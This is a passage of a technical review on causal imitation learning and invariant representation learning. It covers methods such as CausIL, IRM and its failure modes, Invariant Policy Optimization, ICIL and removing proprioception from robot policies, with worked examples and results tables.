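The exact algorithm becomes slow on long tasks. In timing tests for *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, it took 7.1 seconds for one step and 4.1 hours for 2,000 steps. The number of inputs it selects also grows with every step. The paper instead analyzes a short stretch of k + 1 steps and reuses the result throughout the task. For example, if the analysis selects the joint angles from the last two steps, the policy receives the two most recent sets of angles at every step.

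The shortcut is correct if the causal structure is the same at every step and the relevant influences reach back no more than k steps. The second condition can fail even when each arrow in the causal graph is short, because a chain of hidden confounders can link variables that are further apart. A hidden goal that persists through the whole task would also violate it.

The researchers combined the selected inputs with plain cloning, GAIL and two methods based on reinforcement learning, SQIL and IQ-Learn. SQIL assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's recorded steps and 0 to the learner's own, which encourages the learner to return to situations like the expert's. IQ-Learn infers a reward from the demonstrations. Practice in the environment helps both methods avoid the compounding errors of plain cloning.

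They tested the methods on simulated robots in mazes. A four-legged "ant" had up to 1,000 steps and a humanoid up to 2,000. The ant's learner received a wind-disturbed compass in place of the robot's orientation, and the humanoid's learner received a tremor-disturbed vibration sensor in place of the robot's velocity. The graphical analysis excluded these disturbed sensors. At test time, the wind and tremors followed different distributions than in the demonstrations. The table shows success rates with the selected inputs.

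| Method | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6% | 55.9% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Cloning | 77.9% | 39.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| GAIL | 74.1% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |
| SQIL | 90.7% | 45.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| IQ-Learn | 84.3% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 3.0% |

When the same methods received every observation, they all scored 0 percent in both ant mazes and at most 5.4 percent in the humanoid mazes. Under the training distribution of wind and tremors, they had performed about as well as the versions with selected inputs. Even the expert rarely succeeded in the large humanoid maze, so the comparison there is weak evidence.

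Dropping the compass did not always help. When the researchers reduced the disturbance to 15 percent of its usual strength, GAIL did slightly better with the compass than without it in the medium maze, at 80.5 percent against 76.6 percent, and SQIL and IQ-Learn lost only a few points by using it. In the large maze, however, the best method with the compass reached 21.2 percent, while SQIL without it reached 51.8 percent. With the disturbance at half strength, SQIL and IQ-Learn with the compass failed completely in both mazes.

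These experiments show that a single bad sensor can ruin an otherwise good policy, but they are a weaker test of the graphical method. The researchers knew the graph because they built the simulated disturbances. An engineer who distrusted the compass could also have removed it without using a graph. The researchers acknowledge that hiding the robot's orientation violates the full condition for imitation, so the theory does not guarantee that the learner will match the expert.

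### When the measurement is noisy

Sometimes the recordings contain a noisy measurement of the hidden variable. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) shows that a learned policy can fail under distribution shift whether the learner uses this measurement or drops it.

In an example with invented numbers, a doctor escalates treatment for a patient with low blood pressure only if the patient's lactate, a marker of severe illness, was recently high. Lactate is high in 30 percent of all cases and in 60 percent of those with low blood pressure. The learner sees blood pressure and a lactate reading that is wrong 20 percent of the time.

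A clone that uses only blood pressure escalates whenever it is low, because the doctor usually did. In a hospital where low blood pressure is unrelated to lactate, the doctor would escalate in only 30 percent of these cases. A clone that also uses the device's reading does not escalate when the reading is normal, even if blood pressure is low, because the doctor escalated in only 27 percent of those cases. But if another hospital's device misses 60 percent of high lactate levels, the doctor there would escalate in 53 percent of cases with low blood pressure and a normal reading.

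Bo and Ghassami propose instead targeting the action the expert would choose most often if someone set the current state by intervention. In the example, an intervention that lowered blood pressure would leave lactate high in 30 percent of cases, so the target policy does not escalate. This target depends on the doctor's rule and on how common high lactate is overall, but not on the measuring device or on the relation between lactate and blood pressure.

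In the original hospital, the stable target policy matches the doctor's decision in only 40 percent of cases with low blood pressure, compared with 60 percent for the clone that uses blood pressure alone and 80 percent for the clone that also uses the lactate reading. The target policy makes sense only if engineers expect the relations the clones rely on to change.

### How CausIL estimates the target

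The method, CausIL, needs two proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden one. It uses the noisy measurement and the previous observed state. In the example, suppose that the cases with low blood pressure divide as follows:

| Previous blood pressure | Doctor escalates | Lactate reading is high |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40% | 44% |
| Low | 80% | 68% |

CausIL looks for a bridge function h, which assigns a number to each reading so that its average matches the doctor's behavior in both rows:

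- 0.44 × h(high) + 0.56 × h(normal) = 0.40
- 0.68 × h(high) + 0.32 × h(normal) = 0.80

The solution is h(high) = 4/3 and h(normal) = −1/3. These values correct for the noise in the readings on average, though they are not probabilities. When the true lactate level is high, 80 percent of readings are high, and h averages exactly 1. When the true level is normal, h averages 0. The method has therefore recovered the doctor's rule without access to the true levels. Across all patients, 38 percent of readings are high, so h averages 0.38 × 4/3 − 0.62 × 1/3 = 0.30, which is the correct probability of escalation under the intervention.

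With more categories, the same calculation becomes a matrix formula:

P(action if the state is set to s) = P(action | previous state, s) × P(measurement | previous state, s)⁻¹ × P(measurement)

For continuous variables, CausIL estimates h with kernel methods, which fit flexible smooth functions.

The method makes several assumptions:

- The measurement depends only on the hidden variable, not on the current or previous observed state.
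- The previous state affects the action only through the current state and the hidden variable.
- No other hidden variable confounds the current state with the action.
- Every observed state can occur with every value of the hidden variable.
- Both proxies are informative enough to distinguish all the values of the hidden variable.

Transfer also requires the expert's rule to stay the same. The demonstrations do not include the hidden variable, so they cannot confirm most of these assumptions. In the example, the first assumption fails if low blood pressure itself makes the lactate test less accurate.

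Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on intensive-care records from the PhysioNet 2019 challenge, which contain hourly vital signs and laboratory results from several hospitals. The records do not include treatments, so the researchers simulated an expert who chose one of three levels of support from the vital signs and the previous lactate level. They hid lactate from the learner and generated noisy measurements of it.

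One test reversed the relation between the measurement and lactate. The error of the clone that used the measurement rose sharply, while CausIL's error stayed low. Another test included only patients with lactate in the top 10 percent who had spent at least 12 hours in intensive care. CausIL again had lower error than both clones. The theory does not explain this second result, because the selection changes how common high lactate is, and CausIL's target depends on that. Because the actions and measurements were simulated, the study also cannot show whether real clinical data would satisfy the assumptions.

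### The price of each approach

Graphical methods need a correct graph. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* warns that omitting an arrow from a hidden confounder to the action can lead the method to select the wrong inputs and learn a biased policy. Kumor and colleagues consider outside knowledge of the graph unavoidable when variables are hidden.

Instrumental variables are an alternative that does not require a full graph. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) illustrates them with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a learner may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs can serve as an instrument because they change ticket prices but affect sales only through the price. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska,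 2025) uses earlier observations as instruments in imitation learning. Its method allows for both information that only the expert has and noise that nobody observes, and it outperformed earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks. Such methods typically need the noise to be additive or to fade within a limited time.

Data from several environments can sometimes replace the graph. Suppose engineers had demonstrations of the route choice from one site with wind in 25 percent of runs and another with wind in 75 percent. When the compass indicates the exposed route, the expert takes it 60 percent of the time at the first site and 14 percent at the second. An invariance test with enough data would reject the compass. Given only the goal's location, the expert takes the exposed route one-third of the time at both sites, so the goal's location alone would pass. The test selects the same inputs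 as the graphical criterion, but it requires sites with different amounts of wind.

An invariance test can also accept insufficient inputs. In the horn example without the side camera, the driver's action looks like a coin toss given the front and rear views. This is true at every site where the side view is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the two views would pass the test, although a policy that uses them earns only half the expert's reward. A correct graph would show that no set of the recorded variables is sufficient.

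In the lactate example, the test may reject every set of inputs. If hospitals differ in both their devices and the relation between blood pressure and lactate, the doctor's behavior varies between hospitals whether or not the inputs include the reading. CausIL can still estimate its target from one hospital's data, but only if its assumptions about the proxies hold.

Engineers can avoid these assumptions if they can record everything the expert used. Zhang and colleagues prove that cloning from all the expert's inputs reproduces the expert's reward distribution, provided no other hidden confounder affects the action. For the driver who listens for horns, this would mean adding a microphone.

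## Learning invariant representations from raw observations

Selecting inputs works only if some inputs carry the stable causes without the nuisance variables. Images rarely contain such inputs. One example is Colored MNIST, a test problem made from scans of handwritten digits. A network receives each image as two grids of 14 by 14 numbers, one for red and one for green. A red digit appears in the red grid and leaves the green grid blank, while a green digit does the reverse. If the digit's shape is a cause and its color is a nuisance, selecting from these 392 numbers won't help, because any number that shows part of the shape also reveals the color. But adding the two grids gives a grid that shows the shape but not the color.

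This sum is a representation, a function Φ that turns the raw observation into new features. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning such functions from several environments. They point out that invariant causal prediction assumes a meaningful causal graph among the inputs, but pixels do not cause one another, and the causal relations are instead between the objects in front of the camera.

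"Invariant Risk Minimization" gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels by the background, because most cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most camels stand in deserts. The network then fails on a cow at the beach. If 80 percent of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90 percent in another's, the difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Shuffling the two collections together destroys this evidence.

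### One predictor for every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits a prediction into two steps. The representation Φ turns the observation into features, and a predictor w turns the features into a prediction of the target Y. The risk R_e is the average error in environment e. The objective is:

- minimize the sum of R_e(w ∘ Φ) over the training environments,
- subject to the condition that, in every training environment, no other predictor on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

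For squared error and the usual classification loss, the condition means that the average of Y, given the features, is the same in every environment. This is weaker than the definition of an invariant set, which requires the whole conditional distribution to stay the same.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with two inputs:

- X₁ := noise with variance v
- Y := X₁ + noise with variance v
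- X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

The variance v is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The table shows the best linear prediction of Y in each.

| Inputs | v = 10 | v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.00 X₁ | 1.00 X₁ |
| X₂ | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

Only the rule based on X₁ is the same in both environments. A test that compares residual variances would reject even this rule, because the noise in Y differs.

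Pooling equal amounts of data gives the rule 0.06 X₁ + 0.94 X₂. Its mean squared error is 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second, compared with 10 and 20 for the invariant rule, which uses X₁ alone. Using X₂ therefore reduces error greatly as long as X₂ keeps tracking Y. But if v falls to 0.1, the pooled rule's error is 0.88 and the invariant rule's is 0.1. If something fixes the value of X₂, the pooled rule's error grows without limit as that value increases. Minimizing the worst training error would also produce a rule that relies on X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this method amounts to giving the environments different weights, and every weighting here favors X₂.

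### The gradient penalty

Enforcing the condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimization problem in each environment for every candidate Φ. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction directly, multiplies it by a number w that is fixed at 1, and adds a penalty:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero if scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would not reduce the risk in that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

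In the example, take a rule of the form aX₁ + bX₂ and half the squared error as the risk. A short calculation gives the derivative:

v(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b²

The penalty can be zero at both v = 10 and v = 20 only if b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. With a = 0 the rule always predicts zero, and with a = 1 it predicts X₁. Predicting X₁ gives the lower error, so a large enough λ leads to this invariant rule.

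For the pooled rule, the derivative is 0.29 in the first environment and −0.29 in the second, because smaller predictions would help in the first and larger ones in the second. The squares of these derivatives sum to only 0.17, while the invariant rule's total risk is about 14 higher than the pooled rule's. The invariant rule therefore scores better than the pooled rule only when λ exceeds about 82, and even then a compromise between them scores better than either.

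Arjovsky and colleagues tested the penalty on Colored MNIST. They trained a network to classify whether a digit was below five, and deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the images. Color matched the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment, 90 percent in the other and only 10 percent in the test environment.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 87.4% | 17.1% |
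| IRM penalty | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooling, grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

No predictor that ignores color can exceed 75 percent accuracy, so the penalty recovered most of what was possible. The comparison favored the penalty, however, because the original experiment used test accuracy to choose the settings for IRM, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* When they repeated the experiment with random settings and squared loss, the penalty still clearly beat pooling in the test environment. But the network with the best training objective, which an engineer without test data would have to choose, did worse there than always predicting zero.

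### A penalty of zero without invariance

The derivative shows only whether scaling every prediction by the same factor would help. Kamath and colleagues found that a predictor can pass this check without being invariant. They reduced Colored MNIST to a label and two inputs, digit and color, each equal to 1 or −1. The digit differs from the label 10 percent of the time in every environment. The color differs from the label 20 percent of the time in one training environment, 25 percent in the other, and 90 percent in the test environment.

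The invariant predictor gives 0.8 when the digit is 1 and −0.8 when it is −1. The next table shows the predictions the penalty leads to instead when the digit is 1. The other cases are the same with the signs reversed. The last three columns show the average label in each environment, calculated from the stated rates, which is the best possible prediction there.

| Color | Prediction under the penalty | Average label, 20% | Average label, 25% | Average label, 90% (test) |
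|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

In both training environments, the prediction is too high in the first row and too low in the second. These errors cancel in the derivative, so the penalty is zero. In the test environment, half the squared error is 0.38 for this predictor, 0.28 for pooling and 0.18 for the invariant predictor, so the attempt to enforce invariance gave a worse result than ordinary training.

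Adding training environments does not help if the color differs from the label less than 28 percent of the time in all of them. A larger λ increases the reliance on color. The full IRM objective does select the invariant predictor here, so the penalty causes the failure. Arjovsky and colleagues had left open whether such a case existed.

With real networks and images, the damage was milder. The penalty and pooling gave about the same test loss, but the penalty's disadvantage became clearer when the network processed the digit and the color separately.

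Enforcing the condition exactly can fail because sampling error makes the measured rates differ slightly from the true ones, and there may then be no informative predictor that is exactly invariant. In one example with three environments, errors of at most half a percentage point made the solution a predictor that always outputs zero. A soft penalty with a moderate λ tolerates such errors better, but there is no established way to choose λ from the training data.

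### How many environments IRM needs

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the guarantee in *Invariant Risk Minimization* requires both the representation and the predictor to be linear. The guarantee also requires more environments for larger representations. Arjovsky and colleagues considered this second requirement pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments.

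Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, derived a sharper condition for classification. In their model, a label of 1 or −1 determines the averages of two groups of hidden features. The invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the environmental features have averages that differ between environments. The learner observes a mixture of both groups. If the mixing is linear, IRM needs more training environments than environmental features to find the best invariant predictor; otherwise, it relies on environmental features.

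For example, suppose photographs have two environmental features, greenness and brightness. For cows, greenness averages 1 and brightness 2 in one country, and the two averages are swapped in another. For camels the averages have the opposite sign, and the spread is the same everywhere. The sum of the two features averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries, so it looks invariant. But in a new country where greenness averages −1 and brightness −2 for cows, a classifier using the sum would tend to mistake cows for camels. A third training country where both features average 1 for cows would have shown that the sum varies, because it would average 2 there.

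Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that with too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can have lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM would select it. Colored MNIST has one environmental factor and two training environments, which may explain why two were enough there.

Their result for nonlinear mixing is more damaging. They construct a predictor that almost matches the best invariant predictor on the training data and nearly optimizes the penalized objective. In environments far enough from the training ones, it behaves like a pooled predictor on almost every input, and its accuracy is close to zero if the environmental correlations reverse. This can happen because the penalty constrains a flexible network only where there are training data. To prevent it, the training environments would have to cover nearly all possible environments,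 and then pooling would do about as well.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. Kamath and colleagues also give a more favorable result for inputs with finitely many possible values. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the environment, almost any two environments are enough to identify which representations are exactly invariant. Continuity alone is not enough, because the relationship could change outside the range covered in training.

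### Replacing or supplementing the condition

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) responds to these criticisms with an alternative to IRM called MRI. IRM requires the average label for each value of the representation to be the same across environments, while MRI requires this of the average representation for each label.

The new condition removes the false solution in the example with digit and color. Let the prediction be p when both inputs are 1 and q when only the digit is, with opposite signs in the mirrored cases. If the color differs from the label with probability β, the average prediction for examples labeled 1 is

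p(0.9 − β) + q(β − 0.1)

This is independent of β only if p = q, so the predictor has to ignore color. On two versions of Colored MNIST, MRI also came closer than IRM to an oracle, a reference predictor without the spurious cue. The table shows the test losses for each principle with its better optimization method.

| Method | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Pooling | 1.44 | 0.73 |
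| IRM | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| MRI | 0.64 | 0.29 |

IRM's loss of 0.69 in version A is the same as that of a classifier that gives both answers equal probability, so IRM learned nothing useful there. MRI matches features for each label, and Arjovsky and colleagues observe that such methods can fail when the mix of digits changes between environments. For example, if one environment has more sevens among its high digits, the average appearance of a high digit changes, even though every seven still has the same label.

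*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) keeps a version of the IRM penalty and adds a second representation for whatever is specific to each environment. Together, the two representations must predict the label as well as the raw input does, and they must be independent of each other given the label. In a model where some features cause the label and others are its effects, these conditions combined with true invariance identify all the causes and exclude the effects. The method fails if the effects alone also give an invariant predictor, since nothing then distinguishes them from the causes. In tests, its average accuracy was similar to that of other methods, and its accuracy in the worst environment was higher.

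### Invariant Policy Optimization

In *Invariant Policy Optimization*, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) adapt IRM to reinforcement learning by replacing the predictor with a policy and the risk with reward. They look for a representation on which the same policy is optimal in every training environment.

Their algorithm (IPO) avoids the gradient penalty. It builds on *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which treats the environments as players in a game:

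1. Give each training environment its own policy.
2. Let the agent act on the average of these policies.
3. Update one environment's policy to increase the average policy's reward in that environment, while keeping the others fixed.
4. Do the same for the next environment, and keep taking turns.

The game is in equilibrium when no environment can gain by changing its own policy. Changing one policy can turn the average into any other policy, so at equilibrium the average must be optimal in every environment. The updates use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

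In the Colored-Key task, a simulated robot on a 5 by 5 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trained on 48 layouts, half with red keys and half with green, and was then tested on grey keys. The simulator encodes red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5. The table shows the average reward and its standard deviation over ten training runs.

| Method | Red (training) | Green (training) | Grey (test) |
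|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on pooled layouts | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |
| IPO | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |

The gain in average reward is small compared with the variation between runs. The clearer improvement is in consistency.

The invariance principle does not fully explain this gain. A policy that handles codes 0 and 1 correctly but fails on code 5 is still optimal in both training environments, so it satisfies the principle. Ordinary PPO earned as much as IPO with both training colors. Sonar and colleagues also used the raw observation as a fixed representation, because updating the representation brought no benefit. IPO's advantage may come from how taking turns steers the search among policies that do equally well in training. IPO also used a lower learning rate than PPO.

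Another experiment tested distractors more directly. Twenty numbers described the state of a simple linear system. The agent observed one mixture of these numbers that was the same in every environment, plus 1,000 distractor numbers that mixed them differently in each environment. The next table shows the cost in new environments (lower is better).

| Method | 2 training environments | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
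| Pooling | 97.7 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Pooling, two-layer policy | 86.2 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| IPO | 78.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |

A policy with access to the true state had a cost of 32.1. IPO's cost approached this as the number of environments grew but did not reach it. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem is about classification, but it would also predict difficulty with ten environments and 1,000 unstable features. The two-layer policy is a strong alternative. With 100 distractor numbers and two environments, its cost was 50.9, lower than IPO's 56.5.

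Sonar and colleagues also trained a simulated robot with a hook to open doors whose hinges had a friction of 0 or 0.1. At a friction of 1.5, IPO opened 81.0 percent of doors and PPO 78.2 percent, a small difference given standard deviations of about 13 points. The learned behavior differed more, with IPO learning to hook the handle in all five runs and PPO learning to do so consistently in only one. In three runs, PPO pushed with the outside of the hook, which works less reliably when the hinge is stiff.

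### What a representation must keep over time

In a bandit, a representation can discard anything that does not help predict the reward of the current action. This discards too much when actions have later consequences. In CartPole, a standard simulated task, an agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the present reward. But an upright pole that is falling to the left needs a different action from one that is falling to the right. The representation must therefore also keep the velocities, which determine later positions and angles.

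Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) state the general rule for a family of environments in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a block MDP, the agent sees an observation instead of the state, but each observation can come from only one state. The environments share the hidden states, dynamics and reward, but differ in how a state appears, for instance because the lighting changed or a camera moved.

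A representation is safe for planning if any two observations that it treats as the same meet two conditions for every action:

- They have the same expected reward.
- They lead to each group of equivalent observations with the same probability.

For a dishwashing robot, two kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper meet both conditions. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues prove that when the observation consists of separate variables, keeping the reward's ancestors is enough. These are its direct causes, the causes of those causes, and so on through time.

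A single image of CartPole does not meet the requirement that each observation identify the state, because it does not show velocity. An agent that works from images therefore needs several frames. But a history of frames can reveal earlier actions, as the copycat experiments showed.

For linear systems with separate variables, the researchers apply invariant causal prediction repeatedly:

1. Find the direct causes of the reward.
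2. Treat each of these variables as a new target and find the variables at the previous step that cause it.
3. Continue until no new variables appear.

In a simulation with three variables, the third was an effect of the second and influenced nothing else. Using data from three training environments, the method correctly selected only the first two variables. When the researchers set the third variable to new values, a predictor based on those two made no additional error, while the error of ordinary least squares became very large.

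For images, the method trains several networks together. One encoder extracts the state shared across environments, and another extracts what is specific to each environment. Two more networks predict how each part changes after an action, and a decoder reconstructs the next image from both predictions. The shared part must also predict the reward. A classifier tries to identify the environment from the shared part, and the first encoder is trained to make this as difficult as possible.

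Zhang, Lyle and colleagues trained this method on Cheetah, a simulated running robot, with two background colors. With new backgrounds, it predicted the robot's movements better than a model trained on pooled data. The IRM penalty started with a much higher error, improved very slowly and was brittle to tune. They also used the method to train a policy to imitate an expert from two camera angles. At a third angle, the policy's errors grew more slowly than those of the alternatives.

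They also tested reinforcement learning on a cart-and-pole task with an extra input that copied one state variable, multiplied by 1 and 2 in training and by 3 in the test. They added noise to the original variable so that the copy was more precise and the learner would be more likely to rely on it. Over ten runs, the gap between training and test reward was much smaller with their method than with pooling or the IRM penalty.

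These environments meet the theory's main condition, that the reward's ancestors must not differ between environments. A heavier pole would violate it, because the hidden dynamics would change. As with invariance tests, the training environments must also vary enough to expose unstable variables.

Errors also accumulate over time. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues bound the error in a policy's predicted long-term reward by

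(reward error + γ · L · dynamics error) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later, and L measures how quickly the long-term reward changes with the state. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the errors by 100. Both errors are the largest over all possible observations, including those from new environments, so low average errors in training do not guarantee a small bound.

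### Separating state from noise in demonstrations

*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) uses a similar separation when the learner has only recorded demonstrations, with no rewards, trial runs or expert queries. The method assumes that each observation combines a state, which determines the expert's action and behaves the same way in every environment, with noise whose dynamics differ between environments. It also assumes that no hidden variable influences the expert.

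Their method, ICIL, trains an encoder for the state and one for the noise in each environment. The training objective has five parts:

- A classifier should be unable to identify the environment from the state.
- The state, the noise and the action together should predict the next observation.
- The state and the noise should contain as little information about each other as possible.
- The policy should predict the expert's action from the state alone.
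- The policy's actions should lead to observations like those in the demonstrations.

The last part addresses compounding errors. Before training the policy, the researchers fit an energy model, which assigns low values to observations like the expert's and high values to others. ICIL then predicts the observation an action would lead to, and penalizes the action if that observation has a high value.

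The researchers tested ICIL on four simulated control tasks with two training environments each. In three of them, they added copies of state variables, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and 2 in the other. The test environments used random factors between −1 and 1. In the fourth, the video game BeamRider, they rotated the screen 10 degrees to the left or right for training and kept it upright for the test. ICIL consistently scored higher than the other methods with one to 20 demonstrations per environment. Adding the IRM penalty to those methods generally did not help and made training less stable.

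They also used records of intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a public hospital database, to train policies that imitate doctors' decisions about mechanical ventilation. Each of three environments contained 2,000 patients. The researchers added a noise variable that matched the doctor's decision 10 or 20 percent of the time in training and 80 percent in the test. A policy could do well in training by choosing the opposite of this variable, but it would then usually be wrong in the test. The table shows how often each policy agreed with the doctors in the test environment.

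| Method | Original version | With IRM penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Reward-regularized classification | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| ValueDICE | 79.4% | 76.6% |
| Energy-based distribution matching | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| ICIL | 85.5% | – |

The improvement is large compared with the variation between runs, but agreement with doctors does not show whether patients would fare better. Because the noise variable was a separate column in the data, an invariance test like the one Peters and colleagues developed could have found and removed it with enough data, without learning a representation. Of these experiments, only BeamRider required the method to separate state from noise within an image.

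The classifier introduces an assumption that IRM avoids. Bica and colleagues require the state to have the same distribution in every environment, because otherwise the state itself would reveal the environment. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the stable input X₁ has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a strict version of this requirement would exclude it. Similarly, if one hospital treats sicker patients, severity of illness would help the classifier identify the hospital, and training would push the encoder to discard information that doctors need when deciding whom to ventilate.

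## Removing or masking inputs that invite shortcuts

Learning an invariant representation requires data from several environments, and searching for a mask requires trial runs or an expert who answers questions. Engineers who already suspect that a particular input invites shortcuts have two simpler options. They can withhold the input, or train the policy so that it cannot rely on it too heavily. The input may be a whole sensor channel, a channel during one phase of the task, or the part of an image that shows one object.

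### Removing proprioception

Most robot policies receive camera images and proprioception, meaning readings of the robot's own joint angles or gripper position. These readings are precise, but they can become a shortcut. Suppose a robot always practices on a table 80 cm high and has to close its gripper 1 cm above the surface. The gripper is always 81 cm above the floor when it closes, so the height reading alone predicts when to close it. On a 72 cm table, a policy that relies on this reading closes the gripper 8 cm too high.

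Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, found this kind of failure on a real robot. They trained π0, a vision-language-action model, to put a pen into a pen holder, using demonstrations in which the table was always 80 cm high. The results table shows successes in 30 trials.

| Policy | 72 cm | 80 cm (training) | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With proprioception | 0 | 30 | 0 |
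| With readings shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| With random noise of up to 5 cm on the height reading | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| Without proprioception | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Without proprioception, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

Shifting the readings by the change in table height restored every success. Because this changed only one input, it shows that the readings caused the failure. Removing the readings worked almost as well when the cameras had a wide view, and it didn't require measuring the table.

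Across the real-robot tasks, removing proprioception raised the average success rate from 0 to 85 percent at new heights and from 6 to 64 percent when objects or robot arms moved sideways. In shirt folding with the arms shifted by 15 cm, for example, it raised the rate from 18.3 to 83.4 percent. Removal made little difference under the training conditions. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, the average success rate was 94.5 percent without proprioception and 93.8 percent with it.

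Varying the demonstrations helped much less than removing proprioception. A policy that kept proprioception and trained on tables 75 to 84 cm high succeeded in only 11.7 percent of trials at 72 and 90 cm. In the main experiments, however, Zhao and colleagues deliberately fixed the table height and confined the objects to a small area. This made the shortcut unusually reliable in training, so removing proprioception may help less on broader datasets.

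Whether removal works also depends on the format of the actions. The policy in these tests outputs gripper movements relative to the current position. When the researchers had it output joint movements or absolute positions instead, it still succeeded every time under the training conditions but never at new heights or positions. Joint movements fail because their effect depends on the joint angle, which the policy cannot sense. For example, if a one-meter arm has a single joint, turning that joint by 0.1 radians raises the gripper by about 10 cm when the arm is horizontal but moves it about 10 cm sideways when the arm points straight up.

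The cameras must also show everything the task requires. With only an overhead camera, the policy without proprioception succeeded in 21.7 percent of trials at new table heights and 13.3 percent with the pen holder moved. Adding two wide-angle wrist cameras raised these rates to 98.3 and 58.3 percent. Removing the overhead camera then raised both to 100 percent. Moving an object changes the overhead image, but a wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its view stays much the same as in training. With the pen holder 20 cm from its original place, the policy succeeded in 80 percent of trials without the overhead camera and in none with it.

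### When the task needs the input

Proprioception is no longer redundant if the cameras do not show where the robot is. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested this in a simulator by making the robot's arm and palm invisible to the camera that films the whole scene, without changing the physics. The π0.5 policy succeeded in 63.3 percent of trials with proprioception and in 18.7 percent without it.

The need for masking can also vary within a task. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had an image-only policy assemble an object in simulation, but for ten time steps they replaced its actions with those of a policy that also had proprioception. The swap did little harm while the robot continued a movement, but noticeable harm when the robot switched movements and had to locate its next target. They attribute this to proprioception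 reducing the training error quickly, so that the network learns less from small visual differences during these transitions.

Their method, GAP, keeps the input but slows its learning around such changes. A separate network estimates the probability ρ that the robot is changing its movement at a given moment. Each training step for the part of the policy that processes proprioception then becomes

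λ · (1 − ρ) × (usual step)

where λ sets the overall strength. The table shows success rates in simulation for three tasks, with the average over all eight.

| Inputs and training | Pick-place | Push-wall | Threading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 91.8% | 63.2% | 43.6% | 72.6% |
| Images and proprioception | 78.4% | 54.4% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Both, with proprioception masked at random | 86.4% | 79.2% | 47.2% | 73.3% |
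| Both, with GAP | 94.2% | 73.6% | 53.0% | 80.7% |

Proprioception helps in some tasks, although the first two rows support removing it. Threading requires precise movement, and in the push-wall task something blocks the view of the target. In both, a policy that had proprioception but did not depend on it too heavily beat the image-only policy by about ten points or more. Random masking did even better than GAP on push-wall, though not on average.

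Removing a channel leaves any shortcuts in the remaining channels. In *Rethinking Camera Choice*, Xue, Min and colleagues (2026) trained policies without proprioception on images from wide-angle wrist cameras. On a real robot, they enlarged or shrank the image to imitate a different lens. The score fell from 0.75 to 0 when objects looked larger and to 0.5 when they looked smaller. The policy had learned to judge distance from an object's size in pixels, which is reliable only for one lens. When objects looked larger, the robot treated them as closer and did not reach far enough.

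### Hiding a camera during one phase

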